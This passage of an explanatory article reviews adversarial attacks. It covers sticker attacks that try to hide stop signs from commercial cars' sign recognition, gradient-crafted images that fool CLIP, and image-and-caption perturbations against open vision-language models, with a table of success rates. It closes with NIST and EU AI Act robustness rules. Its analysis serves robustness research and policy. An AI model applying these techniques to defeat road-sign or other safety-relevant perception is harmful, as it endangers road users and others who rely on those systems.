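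Every run failed in 28 of the 30 combinations, and every run succeeded in the other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% when their attacks moved from one research model to another. These stickers, like Eykholt's, are large visible changes with no norm bound, so the test doesn't show whether the cars would misread a sign with an invisible change.

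Three runs are few, since an attack that works half the time fails all three in one case out of eight. The team also drove at only 5 mph in bright sunshine, which gave each car plenty of time to detect the sign. They estimate that the results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the US in 2023. That estimate is generous, because it counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four.

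Wang and colleagues suspect that the cars' memory protected them from the attacks. Three of the four models kept a sign in memory until the car had passed it, even if the sign had been in view for only one second and then out of sight for a minute. Suppose a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign, and stickers hide the sign 90% of the time. The stickers must work all ten times, which has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. When the team rescored earlier attacks in this way, some with reported success rates of 50% to 90% dropped to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

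Remembering stop signs can't explain the pattern in the road tests. The one car without this memory resisted all six attacks, and the only car that any attack fooled had it. The pattern is at least as likely to come from differences between the commercial detectors and the public ones that the attacks were designed for.

Memory also makes the opposite attack easier, because a fake sign needs to fool the detector only once. If it has a 10% chance of doing so each time, it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. The road tests covered only attacks that hide a sign.

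### Models that describe pictures

Many current systems, called vision-language models, answer questions about a picture instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. An image encoder turns the picture into numbers, and a language model uses those numbers to produce an answer. The language model has no other information about the picture, so a perturbation that causes errors in the encoder's output can also make the answer wrong.

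Salvatore and colleagues examined CLIP, a widely used pair of encoders that scores how well a picture matches a text. A photograph of a cat typically scores about 0.3 against a phrase such as "an image of a cat", and random noise scores about 0.25. The researchers started from random noise and followed the gradient to produce pictures that scored at least 0.6. The same method worked for a string of meaningless letters. These pictures, though not perturbed photographs, show that a high score from CLIP doesn't guarantee that a person would see any match.

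Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested complete models. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) perturbed images to attack only the encoders of four small open models, and counted an attack as successful if it changed the meaning of the model's description of the picture. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) gave three open models 5,000 altered pairs of pictures and captions and asked whether each picture matched its caption. It designed the alterations on another model, ALBEF, so they had to transfer to the three models tested.

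| Attack | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | LLaVA-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimVLA, the new attack | 68.8% | 70.6% | 94.1% |
| SGA, an earlier attack | 64.7% | 66.6% | 91.1% |
| DRA, an earlier attack | 50.3% | 51.1% | 90.1% |

These high success rates don't measure the encoder's weakness alone, because the attack changes the caption as well as the picture. If the new caption no longer fits, "no match" is the right answer. Every attack also scores above 90% on LLaVA-Mistral-7B, including one that scores only about 50% on the Qwen models, so part of the LLaVA score may be the model's ordinary error on the task. The larger Qwen model was no harder to fool than the smaller one. Among commercial models, the GPT-5 series withstood the attack better than GPT-4.1.

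### What official texts ask for

The 2025 taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is voluntary guidance and sets no required level of robustness. It gives developers a common vocabulary for attacks and lists three kinds of defence against evasion that have remained effective: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal proofs. According to the taxonomy, all three involve a trade-off with accuracy and need extra computing, and designing models that are both accurate and resistant is an open problem.

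The European Union's AI Act, which is binding, treats reliability and security separately in Article 15, which covers high-risk systems such as those used for hiring or biometric identification. One paragraph requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those from their surroundings. Another requires protection against people who try to exploit a system's weaknesses. It also requires measures, "where appropriate", against "adversarial examples", which it describes as inputs designed to make a model err.

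The Act's description is close to Goodfellow's broad definition, so it covers stickers and disguises as well as invisible changes. It mentions no norm, budget or minimum robust accuracy, so neither a benchmark score nor a single successful perturbation is enough to show whether a company complies.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had moved the start dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act lists, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Cars have their own approval rules, so Article 15 won't apply directly to a system that reads road signs. The Act requires the European Commission to take these requirements into account when it writes new rules for vehicles.
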